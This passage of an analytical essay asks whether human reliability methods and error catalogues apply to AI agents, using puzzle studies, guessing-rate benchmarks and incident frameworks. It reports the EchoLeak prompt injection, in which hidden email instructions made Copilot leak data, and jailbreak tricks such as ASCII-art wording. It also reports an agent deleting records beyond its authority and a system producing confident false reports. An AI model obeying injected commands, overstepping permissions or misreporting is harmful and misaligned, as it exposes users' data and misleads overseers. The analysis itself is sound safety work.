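2. The errors of some operators therefore predict the errors of others.
3. AI systems lack these limits, or differ more among themselves than people do.
4. A catalogue of human errors therefore does not carry over to AI systems.

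A large collection of wrong answers shows how alike people's errors are. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses data from more than 1,700 people who attempted abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red.

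The researchers wanted to know which rule a person had followed to reach a wrong answer. They started with a short computer program for the correct rule and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it produced the person's answer, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. This gave an explanation for 49% of the wrong attempts.

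The altered programs were usually simpler than the correct one. On the half of the puzzles with hand-written programs, they were 19% shorter on average, compared with 5% when the researchers applied the same procedure to correct answers. In 45% of the explained errors on these puzzles, the person had used the right kind of operation but picked the wrong attribute. In the puzzle with the red shape, for instance, people often coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people *satisfice*, meaning they settle on an answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one.

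The exact answers varied much more than the kinds of error. The 7,402 wrong attempts included 6,261 different answers. An average puzzle had about ten wrong attempts with eight or nine different answers, partly because people who tried again after being told they were wrong had no reason to repeat an answer. People therefore seem to share kinds of error more than exact wrong answers. Shared kinds of error are enough for a method like THERP, which predicts that someone will choose a wrong switch but usually not which one.

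One reactor operator's errors predict another's partly because operators have similar minds, but also because they have similar training, follow the same procedures and use the same panels. If a method predicts their errors well, its success could be due to its assumptions about people or to the information it includes about the work.

When analysts apply a human reliability method in another industry, the tasks change but the operators are still human. Maguire used HEART to predict aircrew errors during landing, hovering and transit, and compared the predictions with US Army accident records. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the records after he adjusted the records for unreported errors. Boring and colleagues note that such checks are rare, and that analysts generally assume without proof that human performance is stable across industries. Replacing the operator with an AI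 system is the opposite change, because the tasks stay much the same but a different kind of mind performs them.

### Scattered and confident mistakes

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that this change matters a great deal. They observe that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. These patterns help others guess when to check a person's work.

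Schneier and Sanders write that a language model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. They expect some safeguards designed for human mistakes to help, but they also want new ones, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would soon lose patience with.

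This essay relies on examples and does not measure how mistakes are distributed. It also lists several ways in which models resemble people. Models are sensitive to the wording of a question, as people are in opinion polls. They favour familiar place names over obscure ones, and some of them remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. People can talk a model into breaking its rules with the tricks they use on each other, such as pretending the request is a joke. Yet some models have also answered dangerous questions when the wording was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters, a trick that would not fool a person.

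In METR's repeated runs, a model usually succeeded at a given task every time or failed every time, so its mistakes were mostly not random. They may still look random to an observer who expects a model to find the same things difficult as a person does.

### Familiar errors in unfamiliar places

LeGris and colleagues tested this expectation by giving 400 of their puzzles to two reasoning models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran the OpenAI model at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering. Each configuration attempted every puzzle ten times. People solve about 60% of these puzzles on a single attempt.

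The last two columns of the table cover the 56 puzzles that people and all four configurations got wrong at least once.

| Configuration | Puzzles solved | How much shorter its wrong rules were than those in the control group | Share of explained errors with the wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% |
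| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% |

Every configuration oversimplified, as people do, and the most common error was picking the wrong attribute. Less accurate configurations oversimplified more.

The researchers also trained statistical classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the altered programs. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.77 for the two less accurate configurations, and between 0.57 and 0.63 for the two that solved more puzzles than people did. The lower range is not reliably better than guessing.

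Machine errors were still two to three times as likely as human errors to include unnecessary arithmetic, while people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. The classifiers used only simple counts of operations, so a more detailed comparison might separate machine errors from human ones better.

The puzzles that were hard for people also differed from those that were hard for models. The correlation between people's success rates on each puzzle and those of a model configuration was only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the configurations had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. If the success rates followed a bell-shaped pattern, those of people and a model would rank any two puzzles in the same order roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For two model configurations, the figure would be about 67% to 81%. Chance variation in the success rates lowers all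 of these correlations and rates of agreement somewhat.

This helps reconcile the study with Schneier and Sanders. A supervisor who knew only human errors would recognise many of the models' errors but would often be surprised by where they occurred. The error types listed in human reliability analysis are therefore more likely to carry over to models than its judgements about which tasks are risky.

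LeGris and colleagues wanted to study reasoning, so they removed answers that differed from the correct one by only a cell or two, which were probably misclicks. Such slips make up much of a THERP table, so their removal leaves an important gap for anyone interested in operators. The method also explained only about half to three-fifths of the models' wrong answers, and its edits could simplify or alter a rule but not lengthen it. When the researchers tested the full procedure on errors of known types, it identified the right type up to 76% of the time. Other models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the findings about how these two models fail may not apply to stronger ones.

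### Why the errors are similar

People and AI systems can make similar errors without thinking in similar ways. A person who tires of a puzzle and a model with a small reasoning budget both stop searching early, and any solver that stops early is likely to settle on a rule that is too simple. The results for GPT-OSS-120B fit this explanation, since the model oversimplified less when it had a larger reasoning budget. The third step of the argument is therefore partly wrong. AI systems may not have human memory or attention, but they also have limits on how long they search.

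The design of the puzzles may also contribute to the errors. LeGris and colleagues point out that designers tend to put simpler examples first, so a rule that ignores a later exception will fit the early ones, whether a person or a model is looking for it. They offered this to explain why people's partial rules matched the first examples more often than the last. Only one of the four configurations, GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, showed the same pattern. Similarly, a hurried operator and an agent could both miss an exception on the last page of a plant procedure.

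An agent's limits are easier to change than a person's. Its owner can raise its reasoning effort by changing a setting, while a crew in an emergency cannot decide to think much harder. But the description of the operator has to include that setting, since the same model solved 25% of the puzzles at low effort and 72% at high effort.

### Models that guess and models that decline

Schneier and Sanders's other claim was that models do not show when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts how often it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

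The rates range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The claim was too general, at least for factual questions. If each model were given 100 questions beyond its knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer 59 wrongly and Gemini 4 Argon would answer 4 wrongly, and each would decline the rest. Even Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly three.

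This difference affects the chance of recovery. Suppose a company has staff look up the answer whenever its model declines a question. With Gemini 4 Argon, staff would handle nearly all the questions that the model cannot answer. With GPT-6.2 Astra, more than half of such questions would still get wrong answers, so the company would need another check. An analyst who assumed a typical rate for AI models would be badly wrong about both.

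A model could reach a guessing rate of zero by declining every question, so a low rate does not mean that it can answer more questions correctly. The test also consists of factual questions, so it does not measure whether an agent detects that it has connected to the wrong database.

### Runs, models and people

Whether an error record carries over to a new operator depends on how different that operator is from the one recorded. The record's owner may want to predict future runs of the same model, the behaviour of another model, or a model's behaviour from records of people.

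Predictions are safest when they are about future runs of the same model under the same conditions. Two runs use the same trained network, so they have more in common than any two human operators.

Predicting one model's errors from another's is less certain. The correlations range from 0.49 to 0.82, but they come from only two models in four configurations, and three of the six pairs compare GPT-OSS-120B with itself at different levels of effort. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that they often agree on the same wrong answer. The jobs that one model fails are therefore a sensible place to start testing another. One model's error rates are a less reliable guide to another's, since rates of guessing ranged from 4% to 59%.

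Records of human errors are useful mainly for suggesting what kinds of error to look for. Suppose a company can test a new agent on only 50 of the 1,000 kinds of job its clerks do. If it chooses the 50 that the clerks find hardest, it will miss many that are hard for the agent. It would do better to choose mostly jobs that an earlier agent failed, and use records of the clerks' errors to decide what the testers should watch for, such as applying a rule without noticing an exception.

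The error probabilities in a human catalogue therefore do not carry over to machines, and its account of which tasks are difficult mostly does not either. Some of its error types do, at least for the kind of reasoning that LeGris and colleagues studied.

### Language models in the role of a crew

Some researchers use language models to stand in for human operators, which works only if the models make the same kinds of errors as humans. Xiao and colleagues built a simulated control room in which three copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played members of the crew at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Each copy had instructions about its role, rank and typical behavior under stress. The software fed them the events of the accident in order, and they discussed what to do.

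Xiao and colleagues compared each run with the historical record. A Three Mile Island run passed if the crew suppressed at least 90% of its members' doubts, took between 100 and 170 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, and met two other conditions. Seven of the 30 runs produced no usable results, and ten of the 23 valid runs passed (43.5%). For Chernobyl, ten of 19 valid runs passed (52.6%).

These rates overstate the resemblance because a fourth copy of the model acted as a moderator and sent hidden notes to any crew member whose behavior did not fit the history. It stepped in most often because a crew member was being too rational. In the Three Mile Island simulation, this happened mostly when the evidence against the wrong diagnosis was strongest. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, without the moderator, the simulated crew would have changed its mind sooner than the real one did.

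They also report an average delay of 134.8 minutes, close to the historical 138. But they calculated agreement with history only from the runs that passed, and a run could pass only if its delay was between 100 and 170 minutes. The middle of that range is 135, so an average close to the historical figure is hardly surprising.

The model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents, which could help it play the role but could also lead it to the right diagnosis too early. Either way, the simulation shows that a language model can imitate a human error when its instructions describe the error and a moderator corrects it when it strays. It does not show that the model would make the same error without that guidance, and the moderator's interventions suggest that it often would not.

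A better test would use an accident the model cannot have read about, such as an unpublished simulator scenario that real crews have already faced. The agents would receive the same procedures and readings as the crews, with no moderator and no description of how people behave under stress. If the agents struggled with the same actions as the crews, analysts would have some reason to use them to predict human performance.

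## Catalogues of machine error built on these methods

Several groups have catalogued the errors of AI systems. Some adapted a scheme for human error or equipment failure, while others collected failures first and sorted them afterwards. Those who borrowed from human reliability analysis mostly used its categories without its probabilities.

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, explain why these methods' numbers are hard to reuse even when a person does the job with an AI system's help. An analyst could treat the system as part of the ergonomics, task complexity or operator training, but nobody chose the values for these factors with AI in mind, and a system that keeps learning would soon make the analysis out of date. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors. Explaining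 a past event is much easier, because the analyst already knows the outcome and how each system behaved.

### Four functions from a reactor method

IDHEAS, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, divides an operator's response to an accident into mental functions: noticing the relevant readings, working out what they mean, choosing a response and carrying it out. The analyst identifies which of these functions could fail and uses the conditions of the task to estimate how likely each failure is. SPAR-H is coarser, because it puts everything before the action under "diagnosis".

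Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use four of these functions to classify what went wrong in an agent. In one of their examples, a coding assistant has to add payments to a website through Stripe, a payment company:

- **Observation:** it overlooks code that already exists and plans to write it again.
- **Understanding:** it does not grasp what a subscription involves, so it writes nothing to bill customers each month.
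- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer one.
- **Action execution:** it writes the code but leaves out the handling of errors.

Ezell and colleagues call these *cognitive errors* and define them as observable flaws in what an agent produces or does, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They use the four labels to suggest hypotheses about an incident.

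In this framework, cognitive errors come last in a chain of causes. *System factors* are the same for every job and include the agent's training, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to a particular job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. These largely correspond to the external performance shaping factors in human reliability analysis.

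IDHEAS also covers coordination between people, which Ezell and colleagues leave out of their four functions. An analyst who used their list on a group of agents would have no obvious place to record a poor handover.

### EchoLeak and the missing logs

The main case is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that could read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

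The table applies the framework to what Microsoft and the researchers made public.

| Part of the framework | What outsiders know | What would tell them more |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The software around the model let the email in and the data out | Design documents and change logs for its defences |
| Contextual factors | Copilot could read an inbox that attackers could write to | The email as Copilot received it |
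| Observation | Nothing definite | A log of the text the model received |
| Understanding | Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request | The model's reasoning |
| Decision-making | Copilot may have recognised the commands as malicious and obeyed anyway | The model's reasoning |
| Action execution | Nothing definite | A log of its actions and outputs |

Outsiders can partly fill in the first two rows, but they can only guess which of the four functions failed, and the remedy depends on which one did. If the model could not tell the commands from the request, its developers could mark outside text more clearly, but that would do little if the model recognised the commands and obeyed them. The model's written reasoning might settle the question, if it accurately reflected how the model produced its output.

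Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such records, because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documents and details of the tools an agent used, and to give investigators access when an incident is serious enough. When they wrote, however, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

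Full access to the records may still not reveal the cause of an error. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, had combined to cause the problem.

### Causes among the people who build the system

James Reason's best-known model of accidents compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Designers and managers may have made some of the holes years earlier. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use, turns this idea into four levels of cause: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influence.

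Missy Cummings adapted both methods to AI. Her work on AI hazards, including *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025), looks for causes among the people who design, test and maintain a system. An investigation of a driverless car can't start from a driver's unsafe act, because there is no driver. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, she argued that human error had moved from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the software. Such errors are harder to deal with because they stay hidden until something triggers them. In her slides for *Deploying AI*, she adds that maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it.

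In the database example, an investigator using this approach would look beyond the agent's wrong connection and find that people had let the two databases share a password, given them nearly identical names, and never tested the agent with such names. The company can correct each of these problems without knowing what happened inside the model.

The weakness of this approach is hindsight. An investigator who looks far enough back will find a questionable decision behind almost any accident. Other companies may have made the same decision without an accident, but they do not appear in the accident files. A layered scheme can therefore show where a defence was missing without showing how much its absence raised the risk.

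### Equipment methods and a junior operator's procedures

Pan and colleagues adapted a method for studying equipment, *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and the controls against it. Their list for AI systems has 12 failure modes. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excessive permissions and a mistaken target, the warning signs include an attempt at a destructive command, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action. This entry closely fits the database deletion.

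They also sort failures into four levels, all of which could apply to the same deletion:

| Level | In the database example |
|---|---|
| Technical component | The model takes the live database for the copy |
| Operational loop | The agent skips the step of checking its connection |
| Agent's conduct | It deletes records it had no authority to touch |
| Network and governance | A second copy of the model approves the plan |

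Pan and colleagues intend the levels to complement each other, so an analyst can apply more than one to the same incident. This helps when looking for remedies but complicates counting, since one incident can appear under four headings.

Their definition of failure is also stricter than Swain's, because they count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. An agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and asks for help counts as successful, even though it did not finish the task. Applying this rule requires judging the agent's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

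Pan and colleagues' closest link to human work is their proposal to give each agent a standard operating procedure, much like a human operator's. It would list the tools and targets the agent may use, the actions it must not take, the checks it must make, when it should stop or ask for help, and which actions need a person's approval. They recommend specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted computer account's.

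The second half of this advice makes the proposal suitable for a machine, since agents, like people, do not always follow written instructions. In the database example, the procedure would name the copy as the only allowed target, and the agent's account would lack permission to delete anything from the live system, so the limit would hold even if the agent ignored the procedure.

### Lists that start from failures

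Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) built the error categories in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* from observed failures. They collected wrong answers from 83 models on 35 sets of test questions, in areas such as medicine, mathematics, computer code and software tool use, and sampled about 10% of each model's failures, roughly 7,000 in all. A language model compared each sampled answer with correct ones, gave the first major error a short label, and then grouped the labels into broader categories.

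The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The most common is faulty logic, followed by omitting something the question required, and then miscalculation. Omissions are thus prominent both here and in Reason's account of human error, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that researchers had paid them little attention. A test may also not measure what its designers intended. On three benchmarks meant to test knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were more technical, such as miscounting or omitting part of the answer.

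*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 *silent failures* over eight weeks in a single system in daily use, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each failure, something went wrong while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. Eight came from skipped operational steps or faulty diagnostic tools, five from software that hid an error or its cause, four from wrong assumptions in the design and one from a quirk of the computer's environment.

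In the remaining four, the system turned an error into a believable falsehood, behaviour Wu calls *fail-plausible*. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error message ended up among the notes that a language model was supposed to analyse. The model then wrote a confident report about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In another incident, the agent inadvertently saved some notes under a file name that the software reserved for a special purpose, HEARTBEAT.md. For the next 13 hours, the system suppressed every reply to the user. This would have been familiar to Swain, because the file name made a mistake easy to make, as similar labels on two switches do.

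People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. More than 4,000 automatic tests had missed them, partly because Wu's selection excluded failures that a test caught at once. The longest-running failure went unnoticed for 60 days, twice Anthropic's default period for keeping logs.

Wu also describes MAST, a catalogue of failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. Cemri and colleagues built it from more than 1,600 records of agents at work. It sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor specification of the task, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. The second group covers coordination failures, which Ezell and colleagues left out when they adopted only four functions.

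### Whether raters agree

A category is of little use if two analysts would put the same error in different ones. MAST has the best evidence on this point, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how often raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two raters agree on 20% of cases, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on about 90%.

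Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used an easier test, in which a second language model saw an error with two labels, the one ErrorAtlas had given it and another chosen at random, and picked the better fit. It chose the ErrorAtlas label 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a random alternative is usually easy to reject. Faulty logic and incomplete reasoning are much harder to tell apart than a unit conversion error and an inappropriate refusal. Independent raters choosing among all 17 categories would probably agree less often. LeGris and colleagues' harder check, on errors whose type they already knew, gave at most 76%.

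Wu had no independent raters and classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had also helped build and run the system. Neither Ezell and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested whether raters would agree. EchoLeak suggests that analysts without logs would disagree about which of the four functions failed. The Stripe example suggests that some disagreement would remain even with logs, because leaving out error handling could be a failure of action or a failure to understand that payments sometimes fail. Hollnagel's phenotypes should be easier to agree on, because the analyst only has to compare the log with a correct plan.

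### Whether a category predicts the next error

Wu tested prediction most directly, by reviewing 15 incidents and asking whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught each one. The checks would not have fully caught any of them, and would have given a partial warning for only two. In 12 cases, no check covered that kind of problem.

The last nine incidents all fit Wu's five classes. But a broad category can easily fit an error after the event without helping anyone predict it. "The software hid an error" will describe many future failures, but an engineer would still not know which of 40 jobs to inspect. A THERP analyst, by contrast, goes through a particular task and lists the expected errors before anyone performs it.

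Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, are more hopeful about narrowly defined jobs. They argue that no finite list can cover every way a model might fail at every possible task, but that failures repeat when the task, tools, users and standards stay fixed. They assume that the number of known categories grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined, so common categories would appear quickly and rare ones very slowly. Under their cautious estimate, finding five more categories would require examining about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many.

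Arbuzov and colleagues assume this growth rate based on the final sizes of a few catalogues rather than on how any list grew. Wu's experience seems to contradict it, because new forms of silent failure kept appearing in a single system at a roughly constant rate. But Wu was repairing the system and adding defences throughout, and some repairs caused new failures, so the conditions were not fixed in the way Arbuzov and colleagues require.

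A fair test of any of these catalogues would compare two groups of analysts, only one of which has the catalogue. Both groups would read a description of a new agent and its job, then list the errors they expect before the agent runs. If the group with the catalogue predicted the agent's errors no better than the other group, the catalogue would have no predictive value for that job.

### From category to remedy

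The catalogues are more useful for finding repairs. Arbuzov and colleagues note that one remedy often addresses several categories of error. Letting a model run code can prevent mistakes in arithmetic, counting, unit conversion and dates, and software that permits only valid formats can prevent formatting errors. Classifying these errors more finely does little to help a system's owner.

Agreement between raters does not guarantee a useful category. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of 14 models on a set of programming problems, in which two types of error message accounted for 86% of the failures. The computer assigns these types automatically, so raters cannot disagree about them. But one of them, AssertionError, typically means only that the program failed a test, and the programmer still has to find out why.

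Wu's classes lead to repairs more directly because they describe how an error escaped notice. After the false report about Hugging Face, the most important repair was a tiny change that kept error messages out of the data. Wu judged that, for 13 of the 15 incidents, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of similar failures. One bug, a missing line of code, came back in eight other places two days after it was fixed. But as of June 2026, no error had recurred after Wu turned its lesson into an automatic scan of the whole system.

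According to the THERP handbook, people are less likely to skip an item on a long list if there are boxes to tick. The same method might reduce the errors that ErrorAtlas classes as omitted requirements. A developer could test this by having a model tick off each requirement before it answers and measuring how far omissions fall.

Pan and colleagues list controls for every failure mode, but acknowledge that nobody has measured how much their main principles for controlling agents improve reliability in the field.

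### From category to probability

THERP's tables give probabilities of human error, but none of these catalogues gives them for agents. Ezell and colleagues classify incidents but do not count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Cummings's approach has a similar problem because nobody records how many design decisions could have caused an accident. Wu's 22 incidents in eight weeks amount to nearly three a week, but this rate describes one changing system and includes only failures that someone eventually noticed.

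Pan and colleagues calculated rates for self-driving cars from field data. They used reports of *disengagements*, in which a car left autonomous mode, from tests on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's. These figures are still an imperfect measure of safety, since most disengagements are not crashes and a car can drive dangerously without anyone taking over. Pan and colleagues found no comparable field records for language-model agents. Such records would have to include the hours worked or the number of tool calls as well as the failures.

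ErrorAtlas comes closer to a probability because the number of test questions is known. It reports the share of errors in each category, but as Arbuzov and colleagues note, that share is not the probability of making the error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, ten of them through a faulty unit conversion. Conversion errors make up 5% of its errors and occur on 1% of the questions. But if only 50 questions required a conversion, the model made this error in 20% of its opportunities.

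Only the last figure corresponds to a human error probability. To obtain it, someone would have to mark which questions required a conversion. Because ErrorAtlas records only the first major error in each answer, they would also have to leave out any question on which the model went wrong before the conversion. The result would fit into an event tree, where each probability applies only if the earlier steps succeeded.
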